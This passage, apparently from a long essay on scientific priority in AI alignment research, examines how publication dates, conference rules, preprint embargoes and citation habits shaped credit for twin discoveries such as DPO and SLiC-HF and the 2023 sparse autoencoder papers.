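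Secrecy also allows labs to claim too much. If a planning document from 2022 proposed to "train directly on preferences and skip the reward model", that phrase would describe SLiC-HF and IPO as well as it describes DPO, and it would contain neither DPO's loss nor the step in which Z(x) cancels. Yet after DPO was published in May 2023, the document would look like DPO, and the person who wrote it might sincerely remember having invented the method.

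Readers are less likely to overestimate early work when its outline is published. Anyone can read how far Anthropic's proposal in *Toy Models* went. If the company had kept the proposal private and later said it "had dictionary learning in 2022", the claim would have been true, but most readers would have thought it had done much more than outline the method.

A lab can have honest, complete records showing that it had an idea before an academic rival and still not have been first, because an older public paper may contain the same idea. Saphra and Wiegreffe give examples from interpretability, where researchers were linking single neurons to sentiment by 2017 and tracing grammar in attention heads by 2019, before Anthropic existed.

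Independent witnesses could settle some of these questions, but labs have been reluctant to let them publish freely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. A lab could protect its secrets and still prove that a document existed by a certain date by posting the document's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but matches no other. If the lab released the document years later, anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. However, a lab that posted thousands of fingerprints could release only the documents that looked good in hindsight.

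That problem will grow as AI systems do more of the research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One worried that "there's just less information" when a model stays inside a company. Others thought that commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would make results public anyway. These predictions cover AI research in general, but alignment methods found by an internal model would be as hidden as its other results.

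AI agents could improve a lab's records, because software can automatically save and date every instruction, program and result. But they could also make an early note almost worthless as evidence. Suppose each rough idea in a lab's files has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling a given method that an outsider later publishes. With 100 ideas on file, the lab has about a 10% chance of finding a match. With 10,000, which a group of agents could write in a day, a match is practically certain, even if nobody at the lab read or tried the idea. A saved experiment that ran the full method and recorded how well it worked would be much harder to produce by accident.

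## Which date counts

Outsiders can check when a team published a paper, but the same paper may have several dates. Anthropic put *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its own website on 21 May 2024 and did not post it to arXiv until May 2026. OpenAI's paper on scaling up the same method went on arXiv on 6 June 2024. Anthropic published first by 16 days, but OpenAI was first on arXiv by almost two years.

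### What each date shows

Forum posts and the comments under them have public dates, and a comment can be as useful as the post. For example, Tristan Hume's comment under Conjecture's interim report is direct public evidence of what Anthropic was working on in December 2022. However, authors can edit a post without changing its date. Turner's team expanded its section on earlier work after Hendrycks criticised it, so part of the post dated 13 May 2023 was written later.

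A lab chooses the date on its own web pages. Templeton and colleagues dated their online paper 21 May 2024, and there is no reason to doubt it, because two days later Anthropic released a widely noticed public demo of Claude with the paper's Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. For an obscure page, the only evidence of the date may be the company's word and any copies that web archives saved.

arXiv is more reliable because it is independent of the authors, dates every version and keeps the old ones. But the first date covers only the first version. SELM came out two days before XPO, yet the analysis in SELM's revised version uses XPO's proof technique. A reader who applied the original date to the whole paper would get the order of the two analyses backwards.

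Conference deadlines are less obvious evidence. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR required complete papers by 16 September 2026 and allowed no edits until reviewers' comments came out on 29 October. It deletes placeholder abstracts and releases every paper after the decisions, including rejected ones. Papers that authors withdraw after the deadline also stay online. An ICLR submission is therefore good evidence that a team had a full paper by a certain day. Under its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) makes rejected papers public only if the authors ask within two weeks, so a team it rejects may have met the deadline without leaving a public record.

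Acceptance comes months later. It shows that reviewers thought a paper was good enough, but doesn't establish who was first. It still affects how people remember the order, because many reference lists use the conference year. OpenAI's June 2024 paper often appears as a 2025 paper next to an Anthropic paper labelled 2024, which makes them look a year apart.

### How the order changes

| Paper | First public | On arXiv | Deadline of the conference that accepted it | Accepted |
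|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF (Google) | 17 May 2023 | 17 May 2023 | – | – |
| DPO (Stanford) | 29 May 2023 | 29 May 2023 | 17 May 2023 | September 2023 |
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | 13 May 2023 | 20 August 2023 | – | – |
| Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues, Harvard) | 6 June 2023 | 6 June 2023 | 17 May 2023 | September 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 September 2023 | 15 September 2023 | 28 September 2023 | January 2024 |
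| *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic) | 4 October 2023 | Not at the time | – | – |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic) | 21 May 2024 | May 2026 | – | – |
| Scaling sparse autoencoders (OpenAI) | 6 June 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 1 October 2024 | January 2025 |

Google posted SLiC-HF on the day NeurIPS submissions were due, and NeurIPS accepted DPO that year. The Stanford team must therefore have had a complete DPO paper before it could have done anything with Google's. The 12 days between the preprints are the time Stanford took to post a finished paper, so they don't suggest that it was catching up. Outsiders can't compare the version Stanford submitted with the one it posted, but 12 days is not long to add a new derivation and redo the experiments.

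Turner's team published steering vectors first, in a forum post, but Li's team was first on arXiv. Li's paper was also submitted to NeurIPS, so the same deadline required it to be complete no later than four days after the forum post appeared. The two teams therefore almost certainly worked independently.

With sparse autoencoders, the order does not change. Cunningham's team came first by 19 days, and an arXiv search at the time would have found only that team's paper.

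Which date to use depends on the question. The best date for deciding priority is the day other people could first read the result, wherever it appeared, because disclosure earns the credit. The conference deadline can be better for judging independence, since it shows what a team had finished before it saw a rival's work.

### A 2024 paper with a 2026 date

When a paper is posted to arXiv late, databases that use arXiv dates list it out of order. *Scaling Monosemanticity* will appear after two years of research that built on it or criticised it, and papers from 2024 will seem to cite a later paper. A database that also has an entry for Anthropic's web page may count the paper twice and split its citations between the two entries.

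The error could also hide a case of simultaneous discovery. Bikard's program for finding twin papers kept only pairs published at most one calendar year apart. If it took its dates from arXiv, it would exclude Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaling papers before checking any citations, because one would be dated 2026 and the other 2024.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is an extreme case but not the only one. Anthropic published its paper on induction heads on its website on 8 March 2022 and posted it to arXiv six and a half months later, on 24 September. *Toy Models of Superposition* reached arXiv after only a week. One likely reason for the delays is that Anthropic's interpretability team writes for the web. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, readers can click on a feature to see more of the text that activates it, which isn't possible on a printed page. The team also had little need of arXiv to find readers.

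When a lab makes a paper public before posting it to arXiv, the arXiv date makes the lab look slower than it was. This differs from holding a paper back, because everyone could read the paper from the start. A database can easily fix this by recording the date of the earliest public version alongside the arXiv date and sorting by the earlier of the two.

### What the conferences count as contemporaneous

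Conferences have to decide how recent a rival paper must be for reviewers not to hold it against a submission. The 2026 rules differ in how long this window is and which date it is measured from.

NeurIPS used a fixed date, treating papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as generally contemporaneous, so reviewers could not reject a submission by comparing it with them. NeurIPS deadlines usually fall in May, which makes the window a little over two months. The rule applied equally to arXiv papers and published papers. Authors still had to cite and discuss contemporaneous work, and compare results where feasible. Anything that influenced the submission counted as prior work, however recent. Very similar papers were subject to extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit, and the area chair, who oversees the reviewers, settled disputes about dates.

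Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors don't have to discuss work that first became public, in any form, within the two months before the full-paper deadline. Reviewers should regard such work as independent unless the two papers share an author. As at NeurIPS, a team has to cite publications that significantly influenced it.

ICLR 2026 also had a two-month window but counted it from publication at a peer-reviewed venue. The deadline was 24 September 2025, so authors did not have to compare their work with anything published on or after 24 July. They did not have to compare it with papers that were only on arXiv, however old, but ICLR strongly encouraged them to cite any they knew of.

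The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, uses a three-month window, the longest of the four, and applies it to papers with or without peer review. Authors need not run detailed comparisons with work that recent, but should cite and discuss it as far as they can. Reviewers should give authors the benefit of the doubt if they missed an older preprint. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, tells its reviewers that a missing reference is a serious problem only if the work was published at least three months before the deadline, and that published is "not the same as 'put on arXiv'".

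A rival team might post a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, 12 days or four months before a deadline.

| Conference | Preprint 12 days old | Preprint four months old |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Contemporaneous; cite, discuss and compare if feasible | Prior work; can count against novelty |
| ICML | Concurrent; no duty to discuss | Prior work |
| ICLR | No duty to compare | Still no duty to compare |
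| ACL conferences | Contemporaneous; cite and discuss if feasible | Prior work, but leniency if the authors missed it |

The four rules protect the second team about equally when the gap between papers is 12 days, but their protection differs when the gap is four months. OpenAI, for example, submitted its scaling paper to ICLR, whose deadline of 1 October 2024 came a little over four months after Anthropic released *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Under the 2026 rules of NeurIPS, ICML or ACL, Anthropic's paper would be prior work. Under ICLR's, OpenAI would not have to compare its method with Anthropic's, because no peer-reviewed venue had published Anthropic's paper.

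ICLR's rule is partly reasonable, because nobody can keep up with every preprint and a student should not lose a publication over one that few people had heard of. But the rule suits alignment research badly. SLiC-HF and both of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder papers came out without peer review, and a specialist could hardly have missed the Anthropic papers.

None of the four rules mentions blog posts. ICML's wording, "works that have been made public", seems to cover them. The NeurIPS and ACL rules refer to papers, which would presumably include Anthropic's long web articles, but people might dispute whether Turner's forum post counts. A late arXiv date could also cause a dispute. A reviewer at NeurIPS 2026 who looked up *Scaling Monosemanticity* on arXiv would find a date after 1 March 2026 and might wrongly class a two-year-old paper as contemporaneous.

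These rules are meant to stop reviewers from punishing authors for bad luck, not to decide who was first. ICML's presumption of independence is generous, since two months is plenty of time to copy a simple method. Turner's recipe for steering vectors took minutes to try. ICML's rule on influence would require a team that copied it to cite it, but ICML would have no easy way of finding out that the team had copied it.

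### The ACL embargo

For six years, ACL conferences restricted when researchers could make their submissions public. Starting with submissions for 2018, authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until they had a decision. The rule was meant to keep reviewing anonymous, since reviewers may be more generous to a paper if they have seen a famous name on the preprint.

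Authors could still post before the month began, though ACL encouraged them to wait. They could also post an anonymous preprint on platforms that allowed it. The ban on updates was meant to prevent "flag planting", in which a team posts a placeholder early and completes the paper later.

The rule could change who seemed to be first. Stanford posted DPO 12 days after the NeurIPS deadline, which NeurIPS allowed. If the paper had gone to an ACL conference with the same deadline, and the decision had also come in late September, Stanford could not have posted it until then. SLiC-HF's lead over DPO would have grown from 12 days to four months, and DPO would have come out less than a month before IPO.

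The embargo applied only to people who wanted to publish at ACL conferences. It may have made reviewing fairer, but it put academics at a disadvantage in a race with a company. A doctoral student who needed the publication had to comply, even when competing with a lab that didn't need one and could post its results on its own website.

ACL dropped the embargo on preprints for submissions after 12 January 2024. ACL Rolling Review explained at the time that authors may post and discuss preprints whenever they like, and that the organisers try to give priority to reviews from people who don't know who wrote the paper. ACL and NeurIPS still warn against heavy advertising, which can count as a violation at NeurIPS. But NeurIPS explicitly wants authors to have "the date-stamp of a public preprint".

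### What it costs to come second

Contemporaneous-work rules matter only if losing a race does some harm. The best measurement of that harm comes from the protein races that Hill and Stein identified. The losers in these races had already finished their work and would probably have been first if the other team had not existed. The winners were hard to predict, and teams from highly ranked universities sometimes lost to teams from lower-ranked ones. Hill and Stein also adjusted for differences in experience and reputation in case these mattered.

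Losing a race did less damage than stories about scientific races suggest. Losing projects were 2.6% less likely to result in a publication. Their papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and the journals they appeared in ranked 0.19 standard deviations lower on average by impact factor, which measures how often people cite a journal's articles. The papers also received 21% fewer citations and were 24% less likely to be among the most-cited 10% of papers from their year.

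A loss of 21% means that the second paper got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The result of the race between Irvine and Leiden was close to that. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years the papers received 52 and 39 citations respectively, which gives Leiden 43%.

Most of the penalty comes from the journals. Within the same journal, losing papers get only 4% fewer citations than winning ones. Top journals rarely if ever accepted a paper whose authors had lost the race before submitting it. The losers who did get in were already far along in review when the rival structure came out. Some journals have since introduced a grace period for scooped papers, much like the conferences' windows.

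The effects on people lasted longer. Five years after losing a race, scientists were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, with a loss of 34% for newcomers and 16% for veterans. Reputation also affected how readers divided the credit. A well-known team that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations on average, while an obscure team that beat a well-known one received 46%, less than the team it had beaten.

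Structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey overestimated the penalty for being scooped. They thought a scooped team would have a 67% chance of publishing, when the actual figure was 85%. They also expected its paper to lose 59% of its citations, nearly three times the actual loss, which would leave it with 29% of the two papers' combined citations instead of 44%.

These numbers may not apply to alignment research, where preprints often appear within days of a project's end. In structural biology, journals control the publication date and most of the penalty for being scooped. An alignment team that comes second can post its paper the same week, call the other work concurrent and let readers judge. If most of the harm comes from editors who want novelty, it should be smaller in a field where researchers read preprints.

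Losing the race may also do more harm in alignment, because a preprint can reach a rival halfway through a project. A protein team often learns that it has lost when its paper is already with reviewers and it can only wait. Protein teams that lost midway took 1.4 years longer to deposit a structure than teams that had already finished, partly because they added more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. Some also used the winner's structure to help solve their own. This limited the growth in the penalty but made the second paper less independent. The equivalent in alignment might take a few weeks.

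DPO came out second and became the standard, so a later paper can sometimes do better than an earlier one. One case can't show how often this happens, and nobody has measured the penalty for coming second in alignment research. Measuring it would require a record of projects that teams abandoned after a rival's preprint appeared.

### Planting a flag

If credit depends on when work first became public, researchers have a reason to post it before it is ready. People call this flag-planting.

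The best-known attack on early posting came in June 2017 from Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. He criticised a preprint from MILA, a research institute in Montreal, about generating sentences with two competing neural networks. Synced (2017) reports that Goldberg first tweeted that he disliked the work, then wrote a 3,500-word post accusing its authors of "over-selling" and "flag-planting". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who directed Facebook's AI research at the time, defended early posting in a reply on Facebook.

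In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG* (2017), Ehud Reiter, who also works on computer-generated text, observed that much of the discussion concerned papers in second-tier venues. He thought that papers in top venues had major problems too, though perhaps less drastic ones. If he was right, making everyone wait for peer review would not have eliminated weak results.

The case for posting alignment results early is strong. Other teams can use a result months sooner, and can drop a project that somebody else has finished. An early date also protects small teams, since an academic with a good idea but little computing power might otherwise lose credit for it to a lab that could run the full experiment in a week.

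The argument against counting the preprint date is that a team with a quick sketch can take credit from one that does careful work. Suppose one team posts an idea with a toy experiment in March, and another spends until July making it work on real models. Under most of the conference rules, the March preprint is prior work by July, and a reviewer may ask what the second paper adds. Researchers who see this happen will learn to post early instead of waiting until they have tested an idea thoroughly.

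Racing seems to lower quality. According to Kellogg Insight's account of Hill and Stein's research, scientists working on the most sought-after proteins deposited their structures two months sooner than others did, and the structures were significantly worse. But most people in that field rarely post preprints, so banning early posting would not remove the pressure to rush.

Conferences have started to act against the related habit of dividing one result into many small papers. ICML calls these "thinly sliced contributions" and says generative AI has made the problem worse. In 2026 it began to treat an author's submissions to the conference as prior work for one another, so nobody can present the same small idea as new several times. NeurIPS may reject two papers if publishing one would leave the other with too little to add, and ICLR's 2027 rules limit each author to 20 papers. These measures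 reduce the number of priority claims one person can make at a conference, but they don't cover preprints or blog posts.

A better rule is to credit an early text only for what it contained at the time. Under that rule, Conjecture's interim report gets credit for its result on artificial data but not for the language-model results that others published the following autumn. The rule is easy to apply to arXiv preprints because arXiv keeps old versions.

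## Who gets cited

A team can have the earliest date on record and still lose the credit, because later authors decide whom to cite. If they prefer company papers, a lab that came second may get most of the recognition, and the reverse could happen if they prefer university papers. Ordinary citation counts can't show whether they have either preference, because companies and universities mostly work on different problems, and some problems attract more readers than others. Twin papers come closer to an experiment, because they report nearly the same finding but have different authors.

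### Twin papers in patents

Bikard (2018), in *Made in academia*, used simultaneous discoveries to test whether inventors pay less attention to university science. He had identified these discoveries from reference lists, and kept those made by at least one company team and at least one academic team. Only 39 discoveries qualified, with 90 papers between them because some had three or four teams. He found 479 American patents that cited at least one of these papers, ignoring citations by inventors to papers from their own organisations.

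One of the 39 discoveries is a mutation that explains why certain diabetic mice become obese. Millennium Pharmaceuticals reported it in *Cell* and Rockefeller University reported it in *Nature*, both in 1996. When the San Diego company X-Ceptor patented a treatment for obesity and other diseases, it cited the Millennium paper but not the Rockefeller one.

Bikard measured how much the twin papers differed. On average they came out 2.2 months apart, and in 24 of the 39 cases a journal had printed them back to back. He also hired ten postdoctoral researchers to compare the papers without knowing who had written them. Of the academic papers, 45% were judged more detailed than their twins by at least one of these researchers, compared with 17% of the company papers. Inventors tended to cite the more detailed paper, so this should have helped the academics.

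Patents that cited only one of the twin papers were twice as likely to cite the company's as the academic one. The overall gap in citations is smaller because many patents cited both. Out of every 100 patents, about 43 cited both papers, 38 cited only the company's and 19 cited only the academic one. That gives the company's paper 81 citations and the academic paper 62, or 23% fewer.

Personal contacts don't seem to explain this, since the result held when Bikard removed every case in which an inventor had previously written a paper with one of the authors. Academic inventors showed about the same preference as company inventors, though the evidence for them was weaker. Status didn't explain it either, since papers from ten of the most prestigious universities, including MIT and Stanford, did no better than those from other universities. The preference seemed to fade with time. Among patents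 that cited only one twin, the odds favoured the company paper by about 2.5 to 1 in the first year or so, and by 1.7 to 1 after four or five years. Bikard warns against reading too much into such splits of a small sample.

Bikard also interviewed 48 scientists and inventors, a patent lawyer and a journal editor. American patent rules don't require an applicant to cite both papers when two disclose the same thing, so inventors usually cited the one that came to mind first. "If you got one that serves the purpose, that's good enough," one told him. Many distrusted academic results. They thought that academics need publications, whereas a company needs a drug that works, which an error in its research will eventually ruin. Bikard used the interviews to interpret the result, not to test it, and he does not claim that the inventors' distrust is mistaken.

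Bikard's study is good evidence about patents in the life sciences, where most of the discoveries came from, but much weaker evidence about how scientists cite each other. His method of finding twin discoveries selects only cases where scientists had already shared the credit. He suspects that scientists may prefer academic papers, just as inventors prefer company ones, but has only anecdotes to support this. Inventors also favoured American papers, by an even wider margin than they favoured company papers, perhaps only because the patents were American.

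### Company money and citations

A much larger study covers AI, but it could not hold the content of the papers constant. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022, and sorted them by the funders that the authors thanked.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | "High-impact" share |
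|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Only public bodies or non-profits | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

The 12% in the last column makes the advantage of company-funded papers over other funded ones look larger than it is. Each share is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, where the h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, and one with public or non-profit funding needed 893.

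A larger group tends to have a higher threshold, which lowers its share even if its papers are just as good. For example, four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an index of 2, which is half the number of papers. Adding four more papers with the same citation counts raises the index to 3, which is only 37.5% of eight.

Medians are a fairer comparison. The median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding and nearly nine times as many as the median unfunded paper.

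This is a correlation, and company money need not be the cause. Companies may choose topics that were going to be popular anyway. They recruit researchers who already have a following, and they release tools that other people cite whenever they use them, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The type of funding was also a poor guide to any single paper's success. Its correlation with citations was 0.133, and squaring that gives the share of the variation it accounts for, 1.8%. (Gnewuch and Ruas give this share as 13.3%, which is the correlation itself written as a percentage.)

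Gnewuch and Ruas also call company-funded research insular, but the effect they measured is small. The share of its citations that went to other company-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average share for all three groups. The other two groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly, so this is weak evidence that companies are unusually bad at citing outsiders.

The difference in recency is also small. On average, company-funded papers cited work that was 4.8 years old, about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited. A preference for recent work could reduce citations to a forgotten precursor, such as Subramani's 2022 paper on steering vectors, but it wouldn't favor either of two papers that presented the same idea in the same month.

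The study covers the labs' alignment research poorly. Acknowledgements name funders rather than employers, so a paper by Google employees who thanked no funder could be counted as unfunded. The database did not include NeurIPS, where DPO appeared, and the data end before any of the 2023 twins came out. The sample also leaves out papers that labs publish only on their own websites, as Anthropic did with its sparse autoencoder research. Such papers may be becoming more common. The company-funded share of the conference papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies no longer need conferences to get attention.

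### Two groups studying the same models

Where researchers publish affects who reads them. For several years, two groups studied how language models work while reading little of each other's research. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older group, recount this history.

The older group grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. From 2016, its members looked for grammar inside neural networks. They published mainly at ACL conferences, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and got their own track at the main ACL conference in 2020.

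The newer group calls its subject mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term at OpenAI for research on networks that recognise images, and first used it publicly in 2020. At the time, most people who tried to explain such networks highlighted the pixels that had influenced a decision. Olah wanted to trace the computation through the network's neurons and weights, which was a new aim in that field. Some of the researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the group turned to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing much the same aim for years.

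Many of the newcomers came to the field from outside NLP, and often from outside machine learning, because they thought advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. When they began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers did not know the older literature. Belinkov's criticism of representation engineering was one such complaint. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others said that specific results were not new. Popular guides may have made the problem worse, since several began their account of language model research with work from 2021 or 2022.

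Sparse coding is one subject both groups worked on. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers on sparse methods by NLP researchers between 2018 and 2023, including one by Subramanian's team on word embeddings. They contrast this long-standing interest with the response to Anthropic's 2023 paper, which "inspired a flurry of followup work". They give 11 examples, all from 2024, and describe no similar response to any of the seven earlier papers.

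This shows that alignment researchers paid far more attention to Anthropic, but not that they should have cited all seven papers. Some of the seven used sparsity for another purpose. Nicola De Cao and colleagues, for instance, looked for a small set of neurons they could change to alter a model's behaviour, and did not build a dictionary of features. Anthropic's paper also discussed earlier research, including Yun's work on dictionary learning in a transformer. The complaint is more convincing about Subramanian's paper, which used the same kind of network as Anthropic's to make word representations easier to interpret.

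One of the newer group's replies was that it tested whether the parts it found caused the model's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree, since newer studies of attention heads more often check a finding by changing the model and observing what happens. But many older studies of single neurons had also done this. Sparse autoencoders need the same demanding checks, and Saphra and Wiegreffe fault recent work with them for often lacking a causal test.

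Another reply was that the newer research went further. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads did, while Anthropic explained how pairs of heads worked together to continue a repeated pattern. Anthropic also showed that sparse autoencoders could work inside a language model, which nobody could have learned from word embeddings alone. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that the newer group similarly argued that its detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. These are good reasons to publish, but a team can go further than earlier researchers and still cite them.

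The best excuse is that each group could search the places it knew and find little sign of the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers mistook NLP researchers' silence on the forums for a lack of interest, when many of those researchers did not know the discussion existed. ACL's embargo on preprints also discouraged newcomers from submitting papers there.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that research databases do not list the blogs and forums where much of the newer work appeared. When they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found only 23 publications from 2024. Such a search also misses researchers who study the same things but don't use the term. Many NLP researchers have since adopted it, partly because students and funders look for it, but this only makes their new papers easier to find.

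Both sparse autoencoder papers from 2023 came from the newer group, although only one came from a lab, so this divide does not separate labs from everyone else. An NLP researcher who complains that alignment researchers overlooked older work on sparse coding is criticizing Cunningham's outside team as much as Anthropic.

### How credit drifts

Authors rarely decide who deserves priority before they write a reference list. They cite what they know, and when two papers present the same idea, a few common habits can shift credit from one to the other even if nobody intends it.

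In 1968 Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than obscure ones for similar work, including when they make the same discovery independently. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more. The effect favors a lab over academics only if the lab is better known. Anthropic can expect more readers than a team of independent researchers, but a Stanford professor may be more famous than a Google engineer.

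The evidence for the effect is mixed. In the protein races that Hill and Stein studied, well-known teams gained more from winning than obscure teams did. But the inventors Bikard studied paid no clear attention to how much the authors had published or patented. He suggests that they may not have known the authors, or may not have considered a long record a good sign of useful current work.

A discovery's name can also mislead readers about who made it. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, an idea he credited to Merton. The Bradley-Terry model, which DPO relies on, is an example. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used it to rank chess players in 1929, more than 20 years before Bradley and Terry.

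Stigler's law holds because people usually name a method long after it was invented, and they credit the version they learned from. Something similar happened with activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Neel Nanda's guide for newcomers attributed it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Credit tends to go to whoever wrote the version that people learned from, whether at a lab or a university, so a lab that had a method early but kept it private is less likely to be credited.

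Authors also copy references from each other. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied the misprints in citations of a well-known physics paper. They found 196 misprinted citations but only 45 different misprints, which suggested that most of these authors had copied the reference from someone else's list. They estimated that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it.

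Copying citations can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two equally good twin papers have one citation each, and every new author cites one of them by copying from a randomly chosen earlier author. In the long run, every possible split of the citations is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one twin gets at least three quarters of them. If one twin starts with three citations and the other with one, the leader has an 87.5% chance of finishing ahead. These odds are the same whether the leader comes from a lab or a university, but in practice a large lab often has the bigger audience on the first day, which gives its paper a head start.

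Finally, authors cite the paper that best showed them that a method works, or the one whose code they used. This favours labs when a convincing demonstration takes a lot of computing power. When anyone can run the method on an open model, academics can do just as well, and they may do better if the lab's model is private, so outsiders can't repeat its experiments.

### What happened to the twins

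These habits, together with the preference for company papers that Bikard found, lead to different predictions for the two pairs of papers from 2023.

| Influence | Google's SLiC-HF or Stanford's DPO | Anthropic's paper or the outside team's |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for company papers | SLiC-HF | Anthropic's |
| Matthew effect | No clear favourite | Anthropic's |
| Stigler's law | Whichever people learned from | Whichever people learned from |
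| Copied references | Whichever led early | Whichever led early |
| Best demonstration or code | DPO, for its derivation and short code | Divided |

In the first pair, the academic paper received more citations. Slides for a July 2024 university talk on the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues listed 964 citations, about 14 months after it came out. According to Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026), issued in March 2026, DPO ranked second in influence among papers from NeurIPS 2023. The ranking uses citations in both patents and research papers, so it includes the kind of reader that Bikard studied, but it does not separate the two kinds of citation.

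The ranking covers only NeurIPS papers, so it doesn't show how far SLiC-HF trails DPO in citations. Bikard's method for finding twin papers offers a rough check on whether the field treats the two as one discovery. It requires that more than half of the papers citing either one cite both. DPO had 964 citations in July 2024, so at least 483 papers would have had to cite both. That is unlikely because so few people took up SLiC-HF, so the method would probably miss one of the clearest cases of near-simultaneous work in alignment research.

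The preference for company papers evidently did not decide this case. The inventors Bikard studied assumed that companies produce more practical and more reliable research, but here both *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, 2023) and the Stanford team's paper were practical, since each offered a simpler alternative to PPO. Reliability also mattered less than in biology, because people have less reason to rely on an institution's name when they can easily test the result. A drug company may need months to repeat an academic experiment, whereas an engineer with an open model can try a new loss function much sooner.

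The Matthew effect may even have helped Stanford. One of DPO's authors is Christopher Manning, who co-wrote a standard textbook on language processing, and his name would have meant more to many NLP researchers than those on the Google paper. The code and the derivation probably mattered more, since they helped DPO spread among people building open models. Lambert recalls that developing new versions of DPO in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025. Researchers who propose a new version normally cite the original, so DPO's citation count also measures how useful it was as a starting point, and doesn't settle who was first to train on preferences without reinforcement learning.

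Copying would then have widened the gap, since anyone who took their references from the DPO paper would not have found SLiC-HF among them.

Raw citation counts are harder to trust for the sparse autoencoder papers. Databases of journals and conferences may leave out Anthropic's web article. The outside team, Cunningham and colleagues, changed the order of their names for the conference version of their paper, so a program that matches papers by first author and year could split its citations between "Cunningham 2023" and "Huben 2024".

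Individual authors' citations are more revealing. When Saphra and Wiegreffe introduce the sparse autoencoder, they cite both papers side by side, as Cozzens would expect of authors who regard the two as one discovery. But they put Anthropic's first and date it 2023, and date the outside team's 2024, the year of the conference. Cunningham and colleagues were actually 19 days ahead, and posted their third version on the day Anthropic's paper came out, but a reader would naturally conclude from the dates cited that Anthropic was a year ahead.

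Saphra and Wiegreffe divide credit for the method more equally than credit for its influence. They name only Anthropic's paper as the inspiration for later research. This fits the Matthew effect, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic's demonstration was more impressive, even though only the outside team had used open models. One pair of papers is not enough to tell how much of Anthropic's extra credit came from its name and how much from its results.
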